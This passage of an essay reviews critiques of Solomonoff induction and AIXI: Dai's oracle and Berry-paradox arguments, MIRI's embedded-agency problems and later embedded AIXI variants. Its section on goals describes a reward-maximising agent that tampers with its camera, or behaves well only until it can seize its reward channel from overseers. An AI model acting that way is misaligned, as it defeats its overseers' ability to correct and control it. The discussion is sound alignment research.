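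A forecaster, however, needs the ratio M(x1)/M(x). A program can approximate the numerator and denominator from below, but the ratio itself may rise or fall along the way. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) measures how far several versions of the prior are from being computable, and Sterkenburg credits it with the first proof that the forecasts fall outside the enlarged class. The forecasts are only limit-computable. If the class is enlarged again to include all limit-computable predictors, Putnam's construction still works, now using a computer that can consult the answers to the halting problem, and the same happens at every further level. Anyone who wants an actual forecast also has to stop refining it at some point. If a computable rule decides when, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction applies to it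 too.

Sterkenburg is equally sceptical of treating Solomonoff induction as a "gold standard". Any method that a computer can run counts as an approximation to the ideal under some choice of universal machine and time limit, so the advice to approximate Solomonoff induction amounts to little more than advice to consider many hypotheses. He recommends that designers think hard about their methods' assumptions, since every usable method makes some.

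This is a good argument against using the theory to guide engineering, and it supports nostalgebraist's complaint on different grounds. It doesn't settle whether a reasoner with no computing limits should use the universal prior, which is what Dai's argument is about.

### The aliens' black box

In *is induction unformalizable?*, Dai (2005) told a story to a mailing list he ran. Aliens tell humans that some laws of physics are uncomputable, and offer to sell them black boxes that solve the halting problem, meaning that they report whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and find no mistakes. But the AI in charge of protecting Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale. Its programmers gave it the universal prior, which assigns such devices probability zero, so it attributes the sample's perfect record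 to chance.

Dai thought people would start out doubtful and change their minds after enough successful tests. If he is right, Solomonoff's formula leaves out part of what people mean by induction.

Defining the prior with a more powerful computer only moves the problem up a level. If the computer has a halting oracle, the prior gives weight to the possibility that the aliens' box works. But that computer can't solve its own halting problem, and the aliens could offer a box that does.

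Dai had earlier proposed skipping all the levels by replacing programs with definitions in set theory, which can express nearly all of mathematics. In a language with n symbols, a description l symbols long adds n⁻ˡ to the weight of the object it describes. An object that no program can compute, such as a halting oracle, still gets some weight if it has a definition. By 2005 he had noticed that this prior also fails, because it gives no weight to a device that can decide the truth of any statement in set theory.

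The explanation is a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski, which Dai cites in his 2012 post. Tarski proved that a sufficiently expressive formal language can't define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is not true", which would be true if it were false and false if it were true. If the language could describe the aliens' new device, the phrase "sentences that the device approves" would define truth, which is impossible. The language therefore can't describe the device, and a prior that weights things by their descriptions gives it no weight. The argument applies to any language that Tarski's theorem covers, so a better choice of language doesn't help.

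### The Berry paradox version

Dai's other argument uses the Berry paradox rather than aliens. The paradox concerns phrases such as "the smallest positive integer that nobody can define in fewer than fifteen words", which appears to define that integer in thirteen words.

*Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (Dai, 2009) adapts the paradox to probability. Take any probability distribution P over the positive integers, and let x be the smallest integer to which P gives a probability below 1/3↑↑↑3. The arrows are Knuth's notation for very large numbers, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high. Such an x must exist, because infinitely many integers share a total probability of one. But this definition of x is a short description, and a prior that favours things with short descriptions should give x a much higher probability, so P is not such a prior.

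A commenter objected in 2012 that Solomonoff induction would not count this phrase as a description, since no program can use it to compute x. Dai agreed and saw this as the problem, because nobody can be sure that physics doesn't allow a device that finds x and presents it to us. Another reader concluded instead that x should not get a higher probability, however short the phrase. Dai's argument relies on the intuition that being easy to define makes an object more probable even if nothing can compute it, and a person could reasonably reject that intuition.

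Abram Demski, who later co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, asked whether the paradox needs this assumption, and Dai produced a version without it. For each n, a new distribution P′ gives probability 1/3ⁿ to the first object to which P gives less than 1/3↑↑↑n. Everywhere else, P′ is proportional to P. The factor by which P′ exceeds P on these objects grows without bound as n increases, so P doesn't dominate P′. This version is harder to dispute but proves less. It extends Putnam's result from computable priors to definable ones, whereas Solomonoff claimed only that his prior dominates the computable ones.

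### Whether anyone could recognise an oracle

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2005), replying to Dai's story in *RE: is induction unformalizable?*, argued that a finite mind can never have evidence that separates "uncomputable" from "uncomputable with the resources I have", and so should give the two the same probability. In his view, people can formalize induction if they base each proposition's probability on actual pieces of experience that support it. He called this "experience-based semantics" and claimed that puzzles like Dai's never arise within any finite system's experience.

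Hal Finney (2005), in *Re: is induction unformalizable?*, asked what the scientists' tests could show. If they pose a problem they have already solved, a box with somewhat more computing power than humanity will pass. If they instead pose an unsolved problem and check the answer, a box with a fast method for finding checkable answers will pass. Nobody has proved that such a method is impossible (this is the question of whether P equals NP), and Finney found the method much easier to imagine than a true oracle. He added that a box that solved every problem people gave it would probably be worth the money anyway.

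Dai can accept that no test would prove the box is an oracle, because he claims only that the idea deserves more than zero probability. But Finney's point still weakens the story, because successful tests are evidence against guessing but don't favour an oracle over a very powerful computer, which would also pass. Anyone who ends up believing the box is an oracle rather than a computer therefore does so because of their prior beliefs.

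### Predicting well without believing

In the 2009 discussion, Yudkowsky wrote that the universal prior is meant to do as well as any computable probability distribution, including that of a person who reasons computably *about* uncomputable things. He denied that the prior expresses a belief that the universe is computable.

A commenter on the 2012 post applied this to the case of the aliens by proposing a rule for forecasting when programs halt. The rule gives a program no chance of halting at any step if the box reports that it never halts, and a small chance at each step if the box reports that it does. Since the box might be a fraud, the rule combines these forecasts with a fallback. A computer can follow this rule, so Solomonoff induction will find it.

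The penalty for having to find the rule for trusting the box is easy to calculate with *log loss*, which gives a forecaster a penalty of −log₂ p bits when something happens to which the forecaster gave probability p. The penalty is one bit for a 50% forecast and about 0.0145 bits for a 99% forecast that comes true. Suppose the rule takes 100 bits to write, and scientists test the box on 1,000 programs. Half stop within a week, half are still running at the end of it, and the box's reports match every result.

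A forecaster who ignores the box and gives each result 50% loses 1,000 bits, while one who trusts the box with 99% confidence loses 14.5. These figures exclude the loss from predicting the reports themselves, which both forecasters treat as coin tosses. By dominance, the universal prior loses at most about 100 bits more than the trusting forecaster, or about 114.5 in total. After 102 tests, the trusting forecaster would be ahead of the other even if it had started 100 bits behind. Sterkenburg shows that this limit on extra loss, unlike Solomonoff's error bound, holds for every sequence, including those that no computer could generate.

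The AI in Dai's story would therefore not behave as he described. It would soon expect the box to pass the next test and would bet accordingly. It would still give probability zero to the complete, endless list of correct reports, though it would give every finite part of that list a positive probability. This need not make its predictions worse, because the universal prior also gives probability zero to almost every endless sequence of coin tosses and still predicts coin tosses well.

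The guarantee covers only what the forecaster eventually observes. Someone who waits long enough will see a halting program halt, but if a program runs forever, they will only ever see that it hasn't halted yet. A predictor with unlimited computing power could simulate all 1,000 of those week-long tests without any box. An oracle's special contribution is its reports that programs will *never* halt, and no observation can confirm those reports.

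Suppose someone asks the box whether a program halts if it searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. The answer "It never halts" would mean that Goldbach's conjecture, unproved since 1742, is true. A predictor that relies on the box will predict that the search finds nothing this year or next. Those predictions would be just as accurate if the search would take a trillion years to reach the first counterexample, so their success shows little about whether the conjecture is true. The predictor can therefore predict well while being wrong about the conjecture, and Solomonoff's theorems concern only prediction.

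Yudkowsky responded differently to the Tarski argument. In 2012 he first suggested that zero is the right probability because the device is impossible, since someone could ask it whether it will answer "no" to this question. Dai replied that this paradox doesn't arise because his device judges only sentences of one particular logic, not sentences about a universe that contains the device. Yudkowsky then tried to describe such a device in second-order logic, which allows statements about properties of objects as well as the objects themselves. His version tested each sentence against every set in some background set theory. Dai replied that the two devices would disagree about the claim that the background theory is false. As he understood it, no single set is large enough to make that theory true, so Yudkowsky's device would print "true" and his own would print "false". Both men said the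 details were beyond their expertise, and they left them unresolved.

In a later exchange with Yudkowsky, Dai wanted a method that, for *any* formal language, gives some weight to a device that decides truth in that language, or else a principled reason for giving it none. Yudkowsky answered that "any formal language" causes the same problem, because no language in whatever collection Dai has in mind can define truth for all the languages in that collection. Dai agreed that the problem extends beyond Solomonoff induction.

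This broadens the argument but makes it less damaging to Solomonoff induction in particular, because no rival formal prior avoids it. People may do better only in that they don't commit to one language in advance. One commenter suggested asking how humans came up with the concept of uncomputability, and then how an AI might do the same. Nobody in the discussion had a theory of that, and gaps like this helped turn Dai towards metaphilosophy.

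### Whether Solomonoff induction is "good enough"

The 2012 post asks whether Solomonoff induction might still be "good enough" in practice, meaning that an AI approximating it would do as well as any other agent people might build, even though some of its beliefs would seem wrong to them.

In the 2009 discussion, Dai had looked for counterexamples. In one, an adversary with uncomputable powers works out which bit the universal predictor assigns the higher probability and always supplies the other. The predictor is wrong every time, while the rule "always guess 0" is right infinitely often. Yudkowsky replied that the predictor's probabilities would drift towards 50%, so its log loss would exceed a coin-tosser's by only a finite amount. Since an environment can always be designed to defeat a particular decision procedure, he asked for a more natural case.

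Dai responded with a betting game based on the busy beaver numbers. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states can take before halting, and it grows faster than any computable function. The game uses a hidden sequence of BB(1) ones, a zero, BB(2) ones, a zero, BB(4) ones, a zero, and so on. In each round, a bet on 1 pays 2⁻¹⁰⁰ regardless of the hidden bit. A bet on 0 pays 1 if the hidden bit is a zero and nothing otherwise.

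A person who knows the rules can't compute when the next zero will arrive, but can prove that zeros are too rare to be worth betting on. Dai argued that always betting on 1 is the best computable strategy after the first few rounds. The Solomonoff agent does worse because it gives too much probability to zeros in rounds with simple descriptions, such as the round after a run of ones exactly twice as long as the last. Whenever that probability exceeds 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the agent bets on 0 and loses the guaranteed payment. It makes this mistake infinitely often, so its losses relative to the person grow without limit.

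The result is compatible with the log-loss guarantee because the person is relying on a proof about probabilities they can't calculate, not on a computable forecast. A guarantee about forecasts thus doesn't carry over to every decision based on them. Demski had already noted that some uncomputable priors dominate Solomonoff's, so its success against computable rivals doesn't make it the unique best choice. Dai concluded that there was no reason to stop looking for alternatives.

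An AI is unlikely to face a situation close to this game. Whoever runs it must have unlimited time and know the busy beaver numbers, which no known physical process can supply. For a machine that people could build, Neth's dilemma is the more pressing reason for doubt, because any approximation loses the guarantee that made the ideal attractive. The game does show that the universal prior lacks the ability to compare two options by proving something about quantities one can't compute. Dai added that a player often can't prove which option is better. Choosing well would then require a theory of uncertainty about mathematics itself, which he didn't have.

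## AIXI's place outside the world and the research problems drawn from it

Dai asked which worlds the universal prior leaves out. From about 2013, researchers at MIRI raised a different objection, that none of the worlds AIXI models contains AIXI itself. AIXI sends actions to its environment through one channel and receives observations and rewards through another, and nothing else passes between them. A real computer is not isolated in this way, since it gives off heat and a falling object can break it.

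Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, called this assumption Cartesianism, after René Descartes's separation of mind from matter. In *The Problem with AIXI*, he argued that this assumption, not uncomputability, disqualifies Solomonoff induction as a foundation for AI. *Embedded Agency* illustrates the point with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He can hold every possible game in his head, and he never has to think about his own brain because it isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same material, and can alter herself. AIXI resembles Alexei, but any agent that people build will be an *embedded agent*, like Emmy.

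### An agent missing from its own hypotheses

AIXI considers only computable environments, and AIXI isn't computable, so none of its hypotheses contains AIXI. Suppose someone runs it on a magical chip inside a robot, and it learns the physics of the room in detail. Its leading hypothesis is then a program that simulates the room, feeds AIXI's actions into the wire to the robot's motors, and reads the signal from the camera.

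Suppose AIXI considers cutting the chip in half with a laser, leaving the camera and motors intact. In the simulation the chip breaks, but the chosen actions still reach the motors because the program inserts them at the motor wire. AIXI therefore predicts that it will keep moving the robot, and it would destroy the chip for any small reward. The laser example comes from a commenter on *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*, a post by the MIRI researcher Nate Soares. Soares said that such an agent wouldn't pay a penny to stop a cosmic ray from corrupting its code.

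AIXI gives some weight to a rival program in which the motors stop responding once the chip breaks. But that program needs extra code to single out the chip, and everything AIXI observes before the chip breaks fits both programs equally well. If the extra code takes 20 bits, the odds against the rival stay at about a million to one until the chip breaks.

In Bensinger's better-known example, AIXI drops an anvil on its own head to see what happens. This version is easier to answer because the anvil also smashes the camera. An AIXI specialist replied that, for AIXI, death is the same as seeing a black picture and getting the worst reward forever, which it can represent. The specialist added that any learner, human or not, may fail to foresee a danger it has never met. A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* imagined an AIXI running on several linked machines in different places. Whenever one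 machine is destroyed, AIXI can no longer see or act there, and after a few losses it could predict that destroying another would have the same effect.

These replies show that AIXI could often learn to protect its body. They don't help an AIXI running on a single chip, because its first mistake would destroy it. Soares accepted that Bayesian updating would work as well as it can from any given prior, and described his complaint as a "priors problem" rather than an "induction problem".

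Limiting the agent's computing power still leaves it outside its own hypotheses. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, imagines a predictor that considers only programs shorter than some fixed length that take at most *t* steps per turn. Running all of them takes the predictor more than *t* steps per turn. Simulating any world that contains the predictor must therefore also take more than *t* steps per turn, so the predictor assigns probability zero to its own existence.

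Computation also has physical side effects, which Soares illustrates with a game called Heating Up. An agent faces a box of prizes and may take one, for a reward of 1. It can also crack the box open and take ten, but this takes a very large amount of computation, which heats the agent, and a thermometer triggers the destruction of all the prizes if the agent gets too hot. Hutter's time-limited version of AIXI works through an enormous list of programs on every turn and can't reduce how much it computes. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence can't represent the game, because its environments respond only to an agent's outputs and not to side effects such as heat.

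In *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*, Soares described a game in which a robot can swap goods worth $1 for goods worth $100, but its trading partner first inspects the robot's memory for a short program that commits it to the trade. Time-limited AIXI controls the robot's movements but not the memory that holds its own code, so it never gets the $100 goods. One commenter proposed a workaround in which AIXI's output becomes a temporary program for the robot, and a backup then restores AIXI. Another pointed out that the simple program Soares had written to win the game succeeded because he knew the rules in advance. Soares granted that some variant of AIXI could probably be made to work, but he thought this was a backwards way to study self-modification when researchers could use a model designed for it.

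MIRI gave the name *naturalized induction* to the problem of how an agent should learn about a world that contains and computes it. Soares modelled the problem on Solomonoff's, which specifies the possible environments (anything computable), the score (accuracy in predicting the next observation) and the weights (program length). For an embedded agent, the possible environments should be worlds that contain the agent, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of what it means for a Turing machine to contain an algorithm. Scoring is also a problem, because an agent might build better sensors or make its surroundings easier to predict, and it isn't obvious whether either should count as success.

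Before MIRI's report, Orseau and Ring had offered one answer from within the AIXI tradition. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) proposed a measure of intelligence for agents that their environment computes and can modify. Soares objected that, to use this measure, someone must supply a probability distribution that already describes our beliefs about the world. Research on naturalized induction was supposed to explain where that distribution comes from.

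### Goals about the world

AIXI tries to maximize its reward, a number it receives along with its observations. Soares imagines an agent that earns reward when smiling faces appear in its video feed. A capable agent would put a photograph of smiling people in front of the camera and make sure it stayed there. Human overseers could punish tampering, but the agent might then behave well only until it found a way to take control of the reward channel from them.

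The specialist who answered the anvil example was more hopeful that overseers could train AIXI as parents train children, by punishing its early attempts at anything dangerous. AIXI explores only as much as it calculates to be worthwhile, so early punishment might permanently deter it, although the specialist expected this to be very hard to sustain over long periods.

A goal about the world itself would avoid the problem of the photograph, but it is hard to state in AIXI's terms. Soares chooses a deliberately simple goal, creating as much diamond as possible. Diamond consists of carbon atoms each bonded to four others, so a scorer could count those atoms and add up the count over time. But AIXI describes the world by a program and a record of its own actions and observations, and nothing in the program's memory is labelled "carbon". If the program simulates quantum fields, it may contain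 nothing that corresponds exactly to an atom. Soares calls the task of finding a goal's objects inside a world-model *ontology identification*, an ontology being a theory's list of the kinds of things that exist.

More data won't necessarily solve this. Observations can distinguish between programs only by their output, and two programs can output the same camera images even if one simulates a diamond in a locked safe and the other simulates an empty safe. Porter's objection about pain had the same structure, but the difficulty is easier to see with diamond because nobody disputes what diamond is.

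### Certainty about logical consequences

AIXI's formula uses the actual output of every program, so AIXI is never uncertain about what a hypothesis implies. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a box with one chute at the top, two at the bottom and a complicated machine inside. Someone who drops in a ball may be unsure where it will come out because they don't know which machine the box contains. Standard probability theory handles this kind of uncertainty. But someone with the complete blueprint may still be unsure, because tracing the ball's path would take too long. This second kind of uncertainty is called *logical uncertainty*, and an embedded agent can't avoid it because the world it reasons about is too large for it to simulate.

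Logical uncertainty interferes with Bayesian updating too. Suppose a physicist has a theory whose prediction for tomorrow's experiment would take a year to calculate. When the result comes in, the physicist can't yet tell whether it supports the theory.

*Embedded Agency* explains why the problem can't be solved by assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and revising them as proofs come in. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no computable probability distribution can agree with everything that follows from a sufficiently rich theory. A limited reasoner's starting distribution is therefore wrong somewhere, and the reasoner's beliefs can swing back and forth forever as it learns more true mathematics. Soares and Fallenstein report that Hutter and others defined a desirable prior over logical sentences in 2013, and that Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that year that no program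 can approximate it. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical induction, an attempt at a counterpart to Solomonoff induction for mathematical beliefs.

### Agents that reason about each other

Two AIXIs playing rock-paper-scissors would each give zero probability to the other's real way of playing, because both are uncomputable. Replacing them with ordinary programs doesn't help if each program tries to predict its opponent by simulating it. The first would simulate the second, which would simulate the first, and so on, so neither would ever choose a move.

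Game theorists usually look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, each player picks each move a third of the time. But this approach assumes the players start with correct beliefs about each other, whereas AIXI is supposed to learn them. A prior has a *grain of truth* if it gives positive probability to what the other players actually do. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a broad prior that has this property when all the players reason from it.

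Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano supplied the main part of a solution in 2015, the *reflective oracle*. Unlike a halting oracle, it can answer questions about programs that consult it. Given a program and a threshold, it answers whether the program outputs 1 with probability above that threshold. It must say yes if the probability is above the threshold and no if it is below. If the two are equal, it may answer at random, which allows it to avoid contradiction.

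A program can query the oracle about whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is above ½, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that always answers yes is wrong because the program never outputs 1, and one that always answers no is wrong because the program always does. If the oracle answers yes at random half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½. This equals the threshold, where random answers are allowed. The same randomization can produce the random play that rock-paper-scissors requires.

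An AIXI with access to a reflective oracle can include other such agents among its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call this an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness, partly because researchers showed in 2016 that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, so a program can approximate the agent. The oracle solves the grain of truth problem and lets the agent's class of hypotheses include the agent itself. But the agent still has unlimited computing power and knows every consequence of its beliefs, so reflective oracles don't help with logical uncertainty. Wyeth and Hutter add that it isn't clear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

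### How much of the agenda came from AIXI

Much of MIRI's agenda has origins other than AIXI. Soares and Fallenstein divide the design of reliable agents into four topics. Only the one they call realistic world-models, which covers naturalized induction and ontology identification, starts from the work of Solomonoff and Hutter. They trace work on probabilities for logical sentences to the logicians Jerzy Łoś and Haim Gaifman in the 1950s and 1960s. The main obstacle in their fourth topic, how an agent can trust a successor smarter than itself, comes from Gödel's work on what formal systems can prove about themselves.

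Work on the remaining topic, decision theory, draws on philosophers such as David Lewis and on Dai's *updateless decision theory*. A central example is a prisoner's dilemma between two exact copies of one program. Each copy does better by defecting if the other's choice is held fixed, but the copies always make the same choice, and both do better if they cooperate than if they defect. AIXI's formula treats actions as free inputs from outside, so it doesn't specify what "would happen" if a deterministic program did something other than what it does.

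*Embedded Agency* gives an example that comes from logic alone. An agent can take $5 or $10, and it looks for proofs about what each choice would bring. Suppose it proves that if it takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing. It then takes the $5. Both halves of the statement are now true, the second because in formal logic an "if" sentence counts as true whenever its condition is false. The agent can thus prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. Löb's theorem says that any statement with this property is provable, so an agent that searches for long enough will find the proof and take the $5.

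This example does not depend on the universal prior. AIXI supplied some of the agenda's problems, but it had wider influence as a standard. Soares wanted to state the embedded agent's problem as precisely as Solomonoff had stated the problem of prediction, and he expected this to yield useful concepts even if the ideal solution was uncomputable. *Embedded Agency* later organized decision theory, world-models, trust in successors and conflict between an agent's own parts around a single contrast with AIXI. This makes AIXI look more like the common source of these problems than the earlier citations suggest.

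### Embedded versions of AIXI

Researchers in the AIXI tradition have since tried to include the agent in the world it models. The most direct way is to apply the universal prior to the whole history, including actions, so that programs must also account for the agent's choices. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI, and note that people had generally assumed, without proof, that it would fail.

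Wyeth and Hutter study a very simple environment in which each reward copies the agent's last action, 0 or 1. They show that, for some uncomputable sequence of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never becomes reliably confident of the next reward. This failure requires an adversary to pick the actions, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever pick such a sequence itself. If the predictor's probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, however, it learns every deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions. Joint AIXI thus removes the special status of the agent's actions, but its ability to learn remains partly unproved.

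*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by a team mostly at Google that includes Hutter, combines an agent's prediction of its own actions with reflective oracles. Its agents hold beliefs about *universes*, each of which describes the agent together with its surroundings. An agent can therefore consider the hypothesis that damage to its chip changes its later actions. The oracles ensure that the agents assign positive probability to the true universe even when it contains other agents of the same kind, so their predictions of one another converge.

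The design also allows an agent to cooperate with its copy in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two agents each take 1,000 bits to describe. If they are unrelated, describing both takes about 2,000 bits. If they are copies, it takes about 1,000 bits plus a short instruction to use the same program twice. The universal prior thus favours universes whose inhabitants resemble each other. An agent that believes it faces its copy can treat its own choice as evidence about the other's, and cooperate. This is *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action that the agent would be most glad to learn it had taken. Many philosophers reject this theory and judge actions only by what they cause, so adopting the design means taking a side in a dispute that did not arise for AIXI, which stood outside the world.

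The paper proves that its agents approach an equilibrium in which each responds almost optimally to its own beliefs. Those beliefs can still be wrong about actions the agent never tries. Leike and Hutter exploited this weakness in the original AIXI with their dogmatic prior. The new agents also still maximize reward and rely on an oracle with unlimited computing power. The framework therefore addresses the agent's absence from its own hypotheses and the grain of truth problem, but leaves ontology identification and logical uncertainty open.

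Other researchers left the AIXI framework altogether. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed a theory that addresses naturalized induction with a different account of uncertainty, presented in the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). Wyeth and Hutter mention this theory as a more extreme departure than their own. They chose the smallest change to AIXI because they thought researchers had neglected that approach.

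## From the failures of the universal prior to the case for metaphilosophy

Most researchers who found gaps in AIXI tried to close them with better mathematics, but Dai asked how people had managed to find such gaps at all. People once had no concept of probability. Over a few centuries they developed expected value, subjective probability, Bayesian updating and the universal prior, and then some of them decided that the last two were probably wrong or incomplete. In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (Dai, 2010), a LessWrong post, he argued that an AI designed around those two ideas could never have reached that conclusion, and he took this as a clue to what philosophy is.

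### The argument of 2010

The post is short, puts its conclusion first and leaves the fourth step below unstated. In order, the reasoning runs:

1. People have discovered that the universal prior and Bayesian updating are probably wrong or incomplete.
2. An agent that uses them to maximize expected utility (the value of each outcome, weighted by its probability) could not discover this.
3. People therefore have an ability that this ideal agent lacks.
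4. An AI whose builders fix it to the best current theory will keep whatever errors the theory contains.
5. The builders must therefore either solve most of the open problems of philosophy first, or learn how people do philosophy and program the AI to do it.

Dai doubted that anyone would manage either task in the decades he thought were available. He considered the second slightly easier, "or at least less effort has already been spent on it".

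The third step puzzled him because evolution doesn't plan ahead, and noticing a flaw in the theory of induction would not have helped a forager or a farmer. He suggested that almost every possible mind might have the ability, with utility maximizers as rare exceptions, that evolution might have produced it as a by-product of something else, or that people might just have been lucky. One reader replied with a parody on the unreasonable effectiveness of astronomy, in which a webcam too crude to pick out stars stands in for the utility maximizer. The parody favours the by-product explanation, since it is unsurprising that eyes good enough to spot predators can also see stars. Another reader thought that people whose ancestors had to tell stories and win political arguments ought to be able to do some philosophy, though not very well.

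If they are right, the mystery is smaller than Dai supposed. But his practical conclusion still holds, because an AI could lack an ability that people acquired by accident.

### What people discovered

Dai himself based the case against the universal prior on the example of the aliens' black box and the theorem of Tarski's behind it. A commenter on *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* asked what reason there was, apart from intuition, to think that people would be right about the box and the prior wrong. The same commenter thought it an open question whether the universe is computable. That is enough to support the weaker form of Dai's premise, because anyone who holds the question open accepts that the universe might be uncomputable, and the prior can't represent that possibility as a hypothesis about the world.

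The case against updating came from *counterfactual mugging*, a thought experiment about a perfectly reliable predictor that tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it foresees that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100, or $4,950. An agent that updates on seeing tails ignores the case in which it would have won, so it keeps its $100. The predictor foresees this, so such an agent never receives the $10,000 on heads. Dai's updateless decision theory avoids this loss by using the prior to choose a policy for every situation, without updating on observations.

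Readers disagreed about what this proves. One insisted that Bayesian updating is always right and that the only open question is how to approximate it. Another suspected that supporters of the updateless theory were using "updating" to mean updating the wrong thing. The example counts against choosing actions by their expected value after the update, but not against Bayes' rule as an account of belief, since the coin did land tails and nobody recommends believing otherwise. It persuades only people who care about what would have happened had the coin landed heads, and one defender of the updateless view admitted that people may not care about that.

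Dai and his readers also disagreed about whether philosophy makes progress at all. Dai claimed that nearly all professional philosophers accept Bayesian updating and expected utility. A reader who had discussed these ideas with many philosophers guessed that 80% had never heard of either. Others pointed out that a question tends to stop counting as philosophy once somebody settles it, which would make the subject look less productive than it is. The first premise requires only one genuine discovery, whatever the state of the profession.

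### Whether the ideal agent could find its own mistakes

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior, so a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Several commenters thought experience would soon outweigh any prior, which is true if the prior isn't zero. For example, a hypothesis that starts at odds of a billion to one against reaches even odds after about 30 bits of evidence in its favor.

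A Bayesian agent also can't use "none of the above" as a hypothesis to cover ideas it hasn't had yet. Another commenter explained that to update, the agent needs the probability of the data under each hypothesis, and "none of the above" doesn't supply one. The update also depends only on how the hypotheses compare with one another. If two equally weighted models remain and give the agent's whole record probabilities of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and 2⁻¹⁰¹⁰, the agent will favour the better one by 1,024 to 1, just as it would if the probabilities were 1/2 and 1/2,048. A statistician who saw both models go wrong in the same way would look for a third, but an agent with the universal prior already counts every program among its hypotheses, so it has no others to add.

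One sceptic objected by asking what it could mean for such an agent to "realize" that its prior is wrong, given that the prior determines how its beliefs change. This objection is close to Dai's own premise.

The premise is weaker for updating than for the prior. Suppose an agent that updates learns today that it will face the coin toss tomorrow. Committing itself now to pay is worth $4,950, so ordinary expected utility tells it to commit, if it has some way of doing so. A commenter described a Bayesian AI that rewrites itself on these grounds, and noted that the repair is limited. If the agent had already seen tails before it thought of committing, it would refuse to pay and would see nothing wrong with refusing. It can find part of the mistake by its own standards and will never recognise the rest as a mistake. (AIXI can't do even this much, because no action available in its formula changes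 the formula.)

### Predicting a philosopher and being moved by one

Yudkowsky objected to the second premise by repeating his 2009 point that the universal prior includes the reasoning of any computable person. "After all, the human is in there somewhere," he wrote in a comment on *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*.

Another commenter applied this to the aliens' box. If enough successful tests would convince a human that the box is an oracle, the human's program would gain weight as its forecasts succeeded, until the inductor reached the same conclusion. Someone replied that computing an algorithm's output is different from believing it. On this view, the inductor would correctly predict the human's words but think the human mistaken. The first commenter answered that there is no separate step of believing. The inductor's forecast is the weighted mixture of its programs' forecasts, so if one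 program holds all the weight, the inductor's forecast is the same as that program's.

The two seem to have had different programs in mind. Suppose a philosopher sits in front of the inductor's camera and explains why the box must be an oracle. One program simulates the room, including the philosopher, and outputs what the camera will record. The inductor can use this program to predict every word of the explanation without relying on any of it. Another program runs the philosopher's own reasoning on the inductor's data and outputs the philosopher's forecasts. If those forecasts do best, the weight shifts to that program, and the inductor then makes the same predictions the philosopher would.

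In that second case the philosopher does influence the inductor, but only through a record of good forecasts, so an argument that changes no forecast has no effect. Suppose the philosopher writes an essay on why one should pay in the counterfactual mugging. AIXI might predict every character of the essay, but it would still choose its next action by the same formula, because the formula isn't one of its hypotheses and no observation counts against it. Its overseers could teach it to pay by rewarding it for paying, but that would work just as well if the essay were nonsense.

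So the objection largely succeeds for beliefs about future observations and fails for decision theory, ethics and the choice of a prior. The discussion moved partly towards this conclusion. After considering Yudkowsky's reply for two days, a commenter who had defended Dai's point about the oracle apologised for confusing a prior over universes with a prior over streams of observations. Yudkowsky found it potentially convincing that an agent reasoning in logical symbols could sometimes make better decisions in an uncomputable world, though not better predictions of what it would observe. Dai replied that predictions could improve too, if a forecaster may write a probability as a formula that nobody can evaluate.

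Challenged to improve on AIXI, Dai suggested adding a rule. When AIXI sees a series of growing numbers that no short program explains, it should give some weight to the possibility that they are busy beaver numbers. He first wrote that this would "surely" improve AIXI across all uncomputable universes, then withdrew the word. His opponent thought any gain in those universes would make AIXI perform worse in others that look much the same. They were comparing two priors and giving reasons for preferring one, which AIXI cannot do, and neither could state the method they were using.

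### A general ability or a human one

Dai assumed in the post that the flaws in the universal prior are objective, so a mind that can't see them is defective. Ethics seemed different to him, because what people call morality may depend on many details peculiar to human minds. He asked how anyone could tell which subjects are objective and which depend on such details. Later, in the comments, he was less sure which kind the prior is. He leaned towards thinking that choosing a prior is more like choosing values than choosing a decision theory, but said he was highly uncertain. If that is right, an agent with the universal prior has an outlook most people don't share, and it is harder to say that people discovered an error in the prior.

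A reader who returned to *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* after eight years went further and suggested that our philosophical ideas may be as specific to humans as our ethics, while the skill of philosophizing is nearly universal. People like to find simple approximations to things, including their own decisions. Some are narrow, such as "chocolate is usually nice", and others are very general, such as "if I prefer A to B and B to C, I usually prefer A to C". We call the most general ones philosophy. A creature that made decisions by some other mechanism could have the same urge to simplify but end up with a different philosophy.

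This would be a problem for anyone hoping to program only philosophical skill into an AI. The AI might philosophize expertly about how it makes decisions and still reach conclusions that no human would accept. Its builders would also have to give it human judgements to work from and specify whose judgements to use.

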